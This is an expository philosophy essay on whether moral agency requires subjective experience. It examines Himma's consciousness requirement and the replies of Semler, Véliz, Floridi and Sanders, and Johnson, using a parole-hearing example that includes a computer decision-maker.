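# Is subjective experience necessary for moral agency? Himma's argument and the evidence from autism and psychopathy

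## What is a moral agent, and what is meant by experience?

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent must also have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. The disagreement is sharpest over computers and robots, which may one day do much of what a moral agent does without feeling anything.

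Two arguments are often made that moral agency requires subjective experience. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma argued that accountability makes sense only for conscious beings, so a machine could be a moral agent only if it were conscious. Defenders of the second argument, which comes from psychology, hold that people with psychopathy and autistic people have emotional deficits that impair their moral agency, and that moral agency therefore depends on feeling. Whether people in either group have these deficits is disputed.

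A parole hearing can help explain these terms. A man has served eight years for armed robbery and applies for release. His file covers his criminal record, remorse, efforts at rehabilitation and likelihood of reoffending, and includes a statement from the shopkeeper he threatened. Any of three decision-makers could decide his case: a board of people with legal and mental health expertise, a single official who fully understands what the prisoner and the shopkeeper feel but feels nothing in response, or a computer, as in a scenario that Bigman and Gray put to members of the public in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. In each version, the decision-maker refuses parole without justification, because the man has met every condition and poses little danger.

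### Agents and patients

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count morally. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines such a being as one that matters for its own sake. The prisoner and the shopkeeper are both moral patients. Suppose the prisoner also has a six-month-old daughter. She is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Anyone who neglected her would wrong her, not merely upset her father. But nobody would blame her for keeping the neighbours awake. *Moral Responsibility*, in the same encyclopedia, explains that philosophers generally think very young children lack the powers that responsibility requires.

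Whether a being could be an agent without being a patient is less settled. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, the philosopher Jen Semler (2025) reports that most writers treat agents as a subset of patients, but finds no obvious reason why they must be. Many people think animals are moral patients because they can feel pain and pleasure. Anyone who assumes that every patient must feel, and that every agent must be a patient, rules out moral agency for an unfeeling computer without considering what it can do. Semler objects that this begs the question. The computer could conceivably owe the prisoner a fair decision even if nobody could wrong the computer by switching it off.

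### What "moral agency" can mean

Semler counts eight things that philosophers have meant by "moral agent". The meanings that matter most for the question of experience are having moral duties, acting for moral reasons, and being open to blame. The members of the parole board are moral agents in all three senses. They have a duty to decide fairly, they can weigh the man's remorse because it bears on how they ought to treat him, and he can rightly resent them for an unjustified refusal.

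In other cases, a being can fit one meaning of "moral agent" but not another. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell about twenty feet into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois. A gorilla named Binti Jua picked him up, growled at the other gorillas and carried him to the staff at the gate. Hooley's *Moral Animals?* discusses her as a possible "moral subject", a category proposed by the philosopher Mark Rowlands and defined in his *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (2012) as a being that at least sometimes acts because of moral considerations. Sceptics point out that zoo staff had used stuffed toys to train Binti Jua in mothering, and that she may have taken the boy for another toy. But if she did act out of concern for him, she acted for a moral reason, even though no one would have blamed her for leaving him there.

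Semler also distinguishes duty from blame, using the example of Lennie in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie, a man with a cognitive impairment, kills animals and finally a person without quite intending to. He knows, to some extent, that he has done something wrong. It seems right to call his acts wrong but odd to hold him fully accountable for them. Semler therefore distinguishes a "deontic" moral agent, whose acts can be right or wrong, from a "responsible" one, who can also deserve blame. A deontic agent must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts. A responsible agent also needs moral understanding and moral reasons-responsiveness, which is the capacity to notice moral considerations, treat them as reasons and change one's conduct accordingly. A critic could reply that Lennie is responsible to a lesser degree. Semler answers that blame comes in degrees, but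 a being either is or is not the kind of thing whose acts can be wrong.

The word "responsible" also has a much weaker sense, in which whatever causes an outcome is responsible for it. In that sense the computer is responsible for the man's extra time in prison, just as a flood would be if it had closed the building on the day of the hearing. Whether the computer is also a moral agent depends partly on how the term is defined. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes a "standard" view, which requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and subjective experience, and a "functionalist" view, which requires only certain kinds of behaviour and reaction. In the best-known functionalist account, by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, a moral agent has to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and adapt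 in response to what happens. A parole program that revised its own methods using data on which released prisoners reoffended might qualify. Someone who denied that the program was a moral agent might then be disagreeing only about the meaning of the term. The disagreement is about more than the term when both sides use it in the demanding sense, in which a moral agent can act for moral reasons and others can justly hold it responsible.

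### Experience, access and sentience

When a person touches a hot stove, it hurts. The hurting is an instance of subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. The information that the stove is hot also becomes available to the person for reasoning, memory and action, so she pulls her hand away, warns the children and takes more care the next day. The philosopher Ned Block calls this availability access consciousness, and its definition does not require that the person feel anything.

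Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Seeing a square usually feels neither good nor bad. A being that experienced only neutral shapes and colours would have subjective experience without being sentient.

To distinguish access consciousness from subjective experience, philosophers use the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. A zombie that touches a hot stove screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) holds that access consciousness is straightforwardly necessary for moral agency, since a being that could not use information could not respond to reasons. The consciousness requirement is more controversial. It is the claim that a being without subjective experience cannot be a moral agent, even if it has access consciousness.

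The computer at the parole hearing can store the shopkeeper's statement, compare it with the rest of the file and count it against release, whether or not it has any experiences. The official who feels no empathy still feels the hard chair and the boredom of the afternoon, and would feel the heat of the stove. If this official is a moral agent, then moral agency does not require empathy, but it might still require consciousness. As Semler observes, defenders of the consciousness requirement seem to have had mainly felt emotions in mind, so they need to say whether any experience at all would be enough.

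### Empathy, and four terms from psychology

The word "empathy" refers to two capacities. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to, and in line with, what another person feels. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. A board member whose stomach tightens as the shopkeeper describes the gun has affective empathy. The official, who infers from the wording of the statement that the shopkeeper is still afraid, has cognitive empathy. Affective empathy involves subjective experience by definition, whereas the definition of cognitive empathy doesn't require the person who has it to feel anything.

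Psychopathy is a contested diagnosis that combines callousness, lack of remorse, impulsivity and antisocial conduct. Researchers disagree about which of these are central to it, and the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, does not list it as a separate disorder.

Studies usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their records and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total of up to 40. Callousness and lack of empathy make up a single item, and others cover traits and behavior such as impulsivity and early delinquency. Two people with the same total may therefore differ a lot in what they feel.

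Autism is a developmental condition that begins in early childhood. Autistic people communicate and relate to others in ways most people don't expect, and many have intense interests, a strong need for routine or unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. It varies widely from person to person, and the diagnosis does not require a lack of concern for others.

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. It occurs in some autistic people and in some people who are not autistic. Someone with alexithymia can still feel a strong emotion but may be unable to tell whether it is fear or anger.

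The official at the hearing is invented and represents neither people with psychopathy nor autistic people. Whether anyone in either group resembles the official is an empirical question.

### Three claims that people run together

| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A moral agent must have subjective experience. | Any possible being | A being that feels nothing and still meets every requirement of moral agency |
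| (b) Human moral judgment depends on emotion. | How human minds work | People who lack the relevant emotions and whose moral judgment is intact |
| (c) People regard a being as a moral agent only if they think it can feel. | What observers believe | People who hold a machine responsible while believing that it feels nothing |

Claim (c) belongs to the study of mind perception, which concerns the mental capacities people attribute to a being, whether or not it has them. The three claims often appear together. Bigman and Gray, whose own subject is close to (c), cite psychological research on emotion in moral judgment and then Himma's view that a moral agent needs inner experience, before predicting what the public will think of machines. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others, because none of them entails another.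 To show this, it is enough to find, for each claim, a coherent situation in which it is true and the other two are false.

If Himma is right that praise and blame are rational responses only to beings that can feel states like pride and shame, then moral agency requires experience, and (a) is true. But (b) would be false if the board members reached their verdicts by calm reasoning, without emotion. And (c) would be false if the public blamed the computer while believing that it felt nothing, even though blaming it would be a mistake.

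Suppose instead that (b) is true, and that human beings cannot tell a strong case for release from a weak one unless emotion guides them. A computer might still do so by another route, much as someone with no sense of smell can learn of a gas leak from a detector. Semler allows that human moral agency may require emotion but rejects the general requirement. The public might also accept the computer as a moral agent while believing it has no feelings. There is a second gap between (b) and (a), because on some theories an emotion is a process that steers attention and choice whether or not anyone feels it. Anyone who argues that moral agency requires experience because it requires emotion has to rule out those theories.

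As for (c), even if everybody refused to hold the computer responsible until they thought it could feel, they could all be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people once routinely denied moral status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people, and the popularity of those denials was no evidence for them. The public's opinion of a computer also would not show whether the board members had relied on emotion. Some philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh, do want to make how an entity appears to us central to the question. Even on that approach, (c) would show only that a moral agent must seem to feel.

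### Having the capacity and using it

Claim (a) can mean that a moral agent must be capable of experience, or that experience must play a part in each moral act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a matching distinction for responsibility, between having the general powers of a responsible agent and using them in a particular piece of behaviour. According to Semler, several philosophers who seem to reject the consciousness requirement, such as Nomy Arpaly and George Sher, mostly discuss individual acts rather than the general capacity.

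The claim that experience must accompany each act is hard to defend. Drivers press the brake and turn the wheel without noticing every movement. A board member on her fortieth file of the day may refuse the prisoner out of habit, feeling nothing and hardly aware of her reasons, and he could still rightly complain about her. In dreamless sleep that night, she has no experiences but is still a moral agent. These cases don't count against the claim that a moral agent must be capable of experience, because she keeps that capacity throughout.

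Perhaps a being must feel something to learn what wrongness is, but can manage without feeling afterwards. According to Semler, the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno holds that people need emotions during their moral development to grasp the concept. Semler replies that examples or explicit definitions might also teach it. If Rodogno is right, the official and the computer may differ in a way nobody at the hearing could observe. Neither feels anything for the shopkeeper that afternoon, but the official may have felt for other people as a child.

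## How does Himma argue that a moral agent must be conscious?

The usual definitions of a moral agent mention free choice and moral knowledge but not consciousness. Himma accepts those definitions and argues that they presuppose consciousness anyway. By consciousness he means subjective experience. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is something that performs acts.
2. A moral agent is an agent that is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.
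3. To be accountable, an agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong.
4. Knowing right from wrong takes four abilities: having moral concepts, grasping basic moral principles, seeing which facts make a rule relevant, and applying rules correctly to clear cases.
5. Each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.
6. So a moral agent must be conscious.
7. So an artificial agent can be a moral agent only if it can be conscious.

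If the first five statements are true, the last two follow. A critic therefore has to reject at least one of the five, and some have much better support than others.

### How Himma supports each premise

Himma supports premise 1, that agents perform acts, with examples. People and dogs act, but he does not count a tree growing leaves as an act, because agents are beings with intentions. He defines an artificial agent as one that intentional agents manufacture out of existing materials, and he thinks a highly sophisticated computer might qualify. According to Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Himma had already allowed this in a 2007 version of the argument, provided that the computer's behaviour came from intentional states such as desires or decisions.

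Premise 2, which links moral agency to accountability, is a claim about what "moral agency" means. Himma calls it comparatively uncontroversial and supports it with definitions from two philosophical encyclopedias. These are reasonable evidence of usage, though they won't persuade anyone who uses "moral agent" in another sense. Behdadi and Munthe at one point list Himma among writers who think that responsibility may require consciousness while moral agency does not. He can't consistently hold that view, because premise 2 makes accountability part of the meaning of "moral agency", so moral agency requires whatever accountability requires.

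Himma supports the claim that accountability requires free choice and moral knowledge (premise 3) by appealing to general agreement and two cases. If someone injects a woman with a drug that makes her helplessly angry, she does not freely choose what she does next. And we don't punish someone whose psychosis prevents them from understanding that their behaviour is wrong. Both verdicts are persuasive, but the condition Himma attaches to the drug case, that a free agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour, is loose. The anger is the woman's own by the time she acts, so she must lack freedom because she could not resist it. Explaining what the power to resist is would require a theory of free will, and Himma acknowledged in 2007, in a passage that Coeckelbergh quotes, that free will poses "tremendous philosophical difficulties".

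The four abilities (premise 4) are Himma's analysis of what it is to know right from wrong. He illustrates them but does not argue for them at length. The agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp at least the most basic moral principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. It must recognize that this principle applies when somebody shoots a person in the head. It must also apply rules correctly in clear cases, for instance by seeing that the rule governing murder forbids setting fire to a person. These requirements are modest, since people can meet them and still disagree about every hard case. In the formal definition that Behdadi and Munthe quote from the 2009 paper, Himma also requires the capacity to deliberate about what one ought to do.

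The remaining premise, that all these capacities presuppose consciousness (premise 5), matters most. Himma admits that the conditions do not mention consciousness, but in his summary of the paper he writes that it is "reasonable to think" they presuppose it. One argument for this premise is based on deliberation. In the 2007 version, free choice presupposes a capacity for conscious deliberation, and Semler reads the 2009 paper as holding that both deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

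The phrase "conscious deliberation" is ambiguous, though. A board member deciding whether to release a prisoner has the prisoner's record and remorse in mind and can weigh one against the other, which is access consciousness. Himma needs the stronger claim that there must also be something it is like to weigh them. Behdadi and Munthe doubt that rational choice requires such experience. They treat forming goals, holding beliefs and weighing them up as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain circumstances. Stock-trading systems, clinical decision systems and the Go-playing program AlphaGo already seem to have such dispositions within their own domains.

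A defender of Himma could answer that understanding wrongness takes more than correctly identifying which acts are wrong. Someone blind from birth can learn which things other people call red without knowing what red looks like, and perhaps a being that has never minded anything is in a similar position with the word "wrong". The comparison has some force, especially for wrongs like cruelty, where the suffering seems to be most of what makes the act wrong. But it rests on an intuition about understanding that people will not share if they think "wrong" works more like "illegal" than like "red". Semler, who rejects the consciousness requirement, does not share it.

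### Praise, blame and punishment

Himma also argues from accountability, without relying on free choice or moral knowledge. He writes that it "seems irrational" to praise or censure something that isn't conscious, however sophisticated its computations, because praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. Since moral agents are by definition accountable, he concludes that they must be conscious.

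The argument from praise and blame would exclude the computer at the parole hearing even if it passed every test of moral knowledge that the board members could pass. This makes the argument more powerful than the one from capacities, but the argument also depends entirely on one claim about when praise and blame are rational. Himma states that claim in his summary without deriving it from anything else. It is an intuition, although some of his opponents share it.

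The claim also implies that a moral agent needs more than consciousness. To feel ashamed, a being must have some view of itself and feel bad about it. A mouse can feel pain but probably not shame. The 2007 version required less. Coeckelbergh reports that Himma said there that punishment requires that it be possible "to produce an unpleasant mental state", a condition the mouse easily meets. Under that wording, others could punish a person who feels pain, fear and boredom but has never felt ashamed. Whether they could under the later wording depends on how broadly "like" is read in "states like pride and shame". Himma is unlikely to mean that such a person can't be held accountable at all, so the safest reading is probably that a moral agent must be capable of some good or bad feeling in response to praise and blame. If so, the argument, where it succeeds, shows that moral agency requires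 sentience and not merely experience of some kind.

### Undeserved, or only pointless?

Blame can be irrational because it achieves nothing, like shouting at a car that won't start, or because it is undeserved. Blaming a driver for a crash that somebody else caused is irrational for the second reason, even if it would make her drive more carefully. To show that an unfeeling being cannot be a moral agent, Himma needs to show that it would not deserve blame, but his remarks about shame and unpleasant states may show only that blaming it would achieve nothing.

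A critic can widen this gap with a case in which blame is pointless but deserved. If a robber dies before the police identify him, he can no longer feel shame or be punished, but he is still to blame for the robbery. This case does not refute Himma, because his condition concerns what a being is capable of feeling, and the robber was capable of shame when he committed the robbery. A counterexample would need a being that could never have felt anything but was still to blame, and the two sides already disagree about whether such a being is possible.

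The best answer on Himma's side, I think it fair to say, would drop usefulness altogether.

On this view, to deserve blame is to deserve to feel bad about what one has done. A being that cannot feel anything cannot deserve to feel bad, so it cannot deserve blame, whatever good or harm blaming it might do. This would also explain why a recited apology means little to a victim such as the shopkeeper, who wants the man who threatened him to feel sorry. Himma does not spell out this argument in his summary, but it fits his choice of pride and shame as examples.

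The critic's best reply is that blame is only partly about feeling bad. When the prisoner blames the board for refusing him, he also judges that its members disregarded his claim to a fair decision. That judgment could be true of a decision-maker that will never feel bad about anything. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte defend a similar position. They argue that an AI system's behaviour can display "quality of will", roughly the regard or disregard for others that an agent shows in what it does, and that the system can be blameworthy for that behaviour. They mean blameworthy in the sense of attributability, that the conduct reflects on the agent, which is weaker than deserving to suffer. So Himma has a good case that an unfeeling being could not deserve shame or punishment, but he has not shown that it could never be at fault.

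Blaming a machine may not even be pointless. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming AI systems can serve many of the important functions that blaming humans serves. They conclude that there is a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Publicly blaming the parole computer might, for example, show other prisoners that the refusal was wrong and push the prison service to correct it. But whether blame is useful doesn't settle whether it is deserved, since blaming the innocent driver was useful but undeserved.

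Coeckelbergh also objects, arguing that in practice we never inspect anyone's mental states before we blame them. We judge people by how they appear to us, and courts do the same when they reconstruct a crime from external evidence. He proposes that we ascribe "virtual" responsibility to robots to the extent that they appear similar to us, but he adds that only virtual blame and punishment should follow. This concedes a good deal to Himma, whose claim is about real responsibility.

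### What the conclusion says about machines

Himma's argument allows for artificial moral agents, but only if they are conscious. Behdadi and Munthe report that Himma thinks machines could be conscious if they were sophisticated enough and sufficiently similar to typical human beings. The argument does not settle whether any present system is conscious.

A conscious machine would not necessarily be a moral agent. It would also have to choose freely and know right from wrong. Dogs presumably have experiences, and by Himma's account they perform acts, but they are not morally accountable because they cannot deliberate on reasons. The same would be true of a conscious machine with a dog's grasp of morality.

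Some writers of the same period went further than Himma. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, considers the Organic view, on which humanoid robots built with current computational technologies could not be full moral agents. This view depends on Himma's conditional, or something close to it, plus a prediction that computationally controlled systems are unlikely to be sentient. Someone could accept the conditional but reject the prediction.

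If moral agency requires consciousness, we may never know whether a given machine is a moral agent. Himma conceded in 2007 that philosophers have yet to justify even the belief that other human beings are conscious. Coeckelbergh considers this uncertainty a serious objection, since without proof of consciousness we could not hold even a "mass murder" robot responsible. But a condition can be genuine even if it is hard to check. For example, a will is valid only if the person who made it was of sound mind, though a court may be unable to find out ten years later whether she was. The difficulty of proving consciousness therefore doesn't show that Himma's condition is false, though it is a reason to apply it cautiously.

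### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) had already proposed dropping the consciousness condition. They defended a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. It need only be able to act for good or evil, and whether it can depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. Morality then works as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

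Suppose the prison service tracks how often the parole program refuses prisoners who have met every condition, and sets the threshold at zero. The program that refused the man without justification is then evil in this technical sense, whether or not it has a mind. By the same standard, a human official who made one such refusal in a long career would also be evil.

Floridi and Sanders largely agree with Himma about blame. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, they say that we do not blame artificial agents, because they lack a psychological component, but that we can rightly consider them sources of evil. They can therefore accept Himma's intuition about praise and censure and still reject his conclusion, because they deny that a moral agent has to be accountable in his sense (premise 2). Their program is not a counterexample to Himma, since it is not the kind of thing the prisoner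 could hold responsible. Their view lets them say that something worse than a technical fault has occurred without searching indefinitely for a guilty individual. But as Behdadi and Munthe note, it also leaves a "responsibility gap", in which a wrong has taken place and neither the machine nor any human being answers for it.

They also argue against requiring mental states at all, because nobody has privileged access to another agent's mental states. Behdadi and Munthe counter this with the philosopher Johansson's proposal that we keep the requirement but, in practice, treat anything with the right observable features as if it met it. If this works, the difficulty of knowing another agent's mental states gives us no reason to redefine moral agency.

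Other critics used the idea of levels of abstraction to argue against those who had introduced it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of a program with the designer's. To a user, a program may seem to act on its own, but the designer can also see the table that controls it. The paper concludes that a program that cannot modify this table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) re-examined whether a theory of mindless morality can justify attributing moral agency to artificial agents.

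### Johnson's case against computers as moral agents

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, reaches a more sweeping conclusion than Himma's. She lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action: (1) the agent has internal mental states, including an "intending to act"; (2) its body does something; (3) the internal states cause what the body does; (4) the behaviour has an effect in the world; and (5) the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet all but the first. For instance, a computer's internal states may cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine.

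Johnson argues that it lacks a mind, and that even if we counted its states as mental, it would lack an intending to act that arises from freedom. She illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both believe that a woman named Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both have a gun within reach. John forms the intention and shoots, while Jack does not. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom.

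This example does not depend on what it feels like to be John. Behdadi and Munthe interpret Johnson's account as requiring consciousness, but the grounds she states are intention and freedom, so she supports Himma less than the scepticism about computers that she and Himma share might suggest. Himma and Johnson could also disagree about a future robot. If it felt shame, chose freely and knew right from wrong, Himma would have to accept it as a moral agent. Johnson holds that computer systems can never be independent moral agents, however they behave, because they remain products of human decisions.

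Johnson's example of a landmine shows why she thinks this matters. Soldiers lay a mine, and years later a child steps on it and dies. The mine goes off without anyone's help, but its designer made it to explode under pressure and the soldiers chose where to put it, so their intentions still help to explain the death. She says the same of a program that learns to break into computers by methods its designer can't predict. The program is risky to release because it is unpredictable, but the designer and the user still act through it.

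This is a good reason to keep holding designers and users responsible, but a weaker reason to deny that a machine could ever be an agent alongside them. Parents supply a child's genes and much of its upbringing, as the philosopher Powers points out in a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, and the child can still grow up to be a moral agent. Johnson's remarks about freedom do not justify ruling out machine agency either, because she allows that some computers may be non-deterministic and says we have no way of knowing whether this is, or will be, like human freedom in the way that matters.

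## Could a being that feels nothing meet the requirements of moral agency?

Himma thought it reasonable to suppose that free choice and moral knowledge presuppose consciousness, but he gave little argument for it. Some philosophers have since argued that a being without feelings could not care about moral reasons, and others that it could not grasp what "wrong" means or do the right thing for the right reason. Semler replies to several of these arguments. She imagines engineers asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity the philosophers ask for except consciousness. If the finished robot can still do everything a moral agent must be able to do, the consciousness requirement is false.

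Her task is hard because she has to show that the robot could act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand, respond to and be moved by moral reasons, all without feeling anything. Her opponents only have to identify one required capacity that it would lack.

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) is one of the fullest defences of the requirement since Himma's. A "moral zombie" gives to charity, protects the weak, makes threats and betrays its friends just as people do, but takes no pleasure in any of it and feels no guilt. Véliz grants that we can conceive of such a creature and that it could, like a hurricane, do great good or harm. But she denies that it could be a moral agent, and she thinks much the same of computer programs, because "entities that do not feel cannot value" and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. She requires sentience, so neutral experiences would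 not be enough.

### Acting on purpose

On the standard theory of action, what someone does is intentional if her beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these states has to feel like anything. Kaitlyn may go for months without thinking about her belief that Switzerland is a country, but it still leads her to pack her passport for Zurich. Similarly, someone who intends to repaint the kitchen in June need not feel anything about the plan in the meantime.

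Desires are harder, because wanting something often feels like something. Semler's example is Thea, who wants a marker so she can write on a whiteboard. Thea feels no craving for the marker. But she wants to write because she wants to share what she knows, and if we keep asking why, we may arrive at some feeling of fulfilment. Semler doubts that Thea must ever reach that feeling, and points out that she doesn't have it when she wants the marker.

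Thea's case does not fully support Semler's argument. Thea's unfelt wants may matter to her only because they serve things she does have feelings about, and a being that never felt anything would have nothing of that kind. A popular theory that defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action supports Semler better. On this theory, a robot wants to reach the door if some internal state keeps steering it there, rerouting it when a chair is in the way. Rival theories, which tie desire to pleasure, have trouble explaining how pleasure can be part of a desire if satisfying the desire causes the pleasure.

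Véliz denies that machines have desires. If a robot offers to carry someone's groceries, she argues, the person's strained arms trigger an instruction but don't give the robot a reason. The robot doesn't want to help, and has no idea what aching arms feel like. Only the last of these points is about feeling, and much of her case against algorithms isn't about feeling either. She says a self-driving car cannot decide to spend the day in the countryside, a killer robot cannot become a pacifist, and nobody can persuade a program to give up the goal its programmers gave it. She was writing in 2021, and chatbots now often change their answers when a user argues with them, though this may not amount to being persuaded. Semler agrees that existing AI systems are not moral agents, on the grounds that they lack mental states and show only minimal moral competence. The limits of present programs therefore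 can't settle the disagreement. The zombie is a better test, since it could resign from a job it had come to think immoral.

### Having the concept of wrongness

Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that an unfeeling being would lack these concepts too. According to Semler, Rodogno thinks that people can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if they "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", which roughly means knowing when an emotion such as guilt or anger is warranted.

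Rodogno, too, compares "wrong" with "red", but he imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno says she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods, because those depend on how colours look. In the same way, he argues, only someone with moral emotions can grasp certain parts of morality.

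Semler replies that this sets the bar too high, because someone can miss a few inferences and still have the concept. People can have the concept of sandpaper, and know that it is rough, without ever having touched any. She adds that the blind woman could learn that blue calms people, and even which neural mechanisms explain it. The woman might also work out for herself that red suggests anger, because it is the colour of fire and blood.

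Rodogno's formula is also more compatible with an unfeeling moral agent than the comparison with colour suggests. A person can know when an emotion is warranted without having felt it. Someone who has never been jealous can see that it is unreasonable for a man to be jealous because his wife thanked a bus driver. An unfeeling being might likewise know that guilt is warranted after a betrayal but not after an unavoidable accident. Rodogno could answer that the person who has never been jealous has been hurt or afraid, and uses that experience to work out when jealousy is warranted. But he would then be claiming only that a moral agent needs some feelings, not that it needs the particular emotions that go with wrongness.

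Pain is the most important test, because so much of morality concerns it. Semler distinguishes the first-personal concept of pain, which draws on how pain feels, from a third-personal concept, which we use to think about other people's pain. An unfeeling being could have only the third-personal concept. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. In her view, though, having moral concepts takes more than producing the right words. The being must also be able to combine those concepts in new ways and to tell moral rules from mere conventions, such as a rule about which fork to use.

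She also points out that a philosophical zombie would use moral concepts exactly as humans do. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the zombie has these concepts unless having a concept just means using it properly. Semler takes roughly that view, citing Rodogno. Someone who thinks the meaning of "wrong" comes partly from experience would say the zombie uses the word correctly without knowing what it means.

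### Responding to moral reasons

Semler illustrates moral reasons-responsiveness with the example of Aleks, who is choosing between two ways home. Taking the short way would injure a bystander, so Aleks has to notice this, count it as a reason and let it change his route.

People often notice that something is morally relevant because it upsets them. An unfeeling being would have to notice it in other ways. It could apply a definition of a rights violation to what it sees, believe people when they say they are in pain, or look for the neural activity that accompanies pain. Semler allows that it might have to rely on these methods more than people do. To count the injury as a reason, it would have to give the injury weight when comparing the two routes. To be guided by that reason, it would have to be disposed to choose differently if the facts were different. For instance, if it were dividing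 money between two people and learned that one had stolen from the other, it would change the shares.

Véliz thinks a being that feels nothing would still lack something, because an agent can respond to a reason only if it can feel the reason's pull. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz thinks it is unclear whether a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason the woman gave.

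To test this, suppose the woman is bleeding badly and the zombie is pressing on the wound, which hurts, so she asks it to stop. A machine that just obeyed complaints would let go, but a being that responded to her reasons would see that her life mattered more than the pain, keep pressing and explain why. Véliz herself makes a similar point about a machine programmed never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. The machine would refuse to vaccinate children, and adding an exception for vaccinations would leave countless other cases unsolved. This is a good objection to crude rules, but it doesn't apply to the zombie, which would keep pressing on the wound and vaccinate the children whenever a sensible person would.

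The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made rules central to their 2015 case against autonomous weapons. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument that a robot cannot exercise moral judgment. A robot could do so only if someone could reduce moral judgment to a complete list of principles. They argue that nobody can, because however subtle the list, following it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases.

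Purves and his co-authors do not say what moral judgment requires. They mention phenomenal consciousness and practical wisdom as possibilities, so even if their argument succeeds, it does not establish that consciousness is required. The argument's first premise is also weak. *Should we stop killer robots?* objects that a machine can learn from large numbers of examples without anyone writing down the principles it ends up using. This objection has become stronger since 2015, because most leading AI systems now learn this way. Semler adds that if the problem is with lists of rules, it is a problem with how people program machines, not with machines' lack of consciousness.

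Purves and his co-authors' second argument would apply even to a machine that made decisions as well as a human. They argue that those who decide whom to kill in war must act for the right reasons. They discuss a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. Although an autonomous weapon would not act from hatred, it would not act for the right reasons either.

The article *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons, and that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong ones may be preferable. This reply is about which weapons to use. It accepts that the machine has no moral reasons of its own, so it does not address whether an unfeeling being could ever have them, which is the issue raised by the consciousness requirement. Semler argues that such a being could. If it believes that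 helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason. This argument is hard to resist for anyone who accepts that beliefs and desires need not be felt. Semler complains that some of the same authors later said outright that robots cannot act for reasons because they lack consciousness, but did not explain why.

### What would move it to act?

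Véliz offers an explanation based on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. When we think of doing something that might injure someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, and we feel pleasure at the thought of making a friend happy. A machine that felt nothing would have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one counts.

Semler answers that people do not do everything for their own pleasure. Most philosophers agree, and accept that people sometimes do what is right simply because it is right. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Véliz's point, because an unselfish motive can still be a feeling. A woman who sits with a dying neighbour may be thinking only of him and still be there because she feels for him.

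Semler's second reply works better. An unfeeling being could want other people to do well, if desires are defined by their function. This fits Hume's view that action needs a desire as well as a belief, because he also thought there were "calm" desires, which people know more by their effects than by how they feel. If an unfeeling being kept turning down money to keep a promise, even when nobody was watching, it would be odd to say that the promise didn't matter to it. Véliz can insist that ranking a promise above money is not the same as valuing it. She thinks an unfeeling being would lack, among other things, the ability to reflect on its goals and endorse them or give them up. But a zombie could do all of that, at least as far as anyone could observe. Her objection then depends on the claim that valuing something partly consists of having feelings about it, which people who define desires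 by their function will deny.

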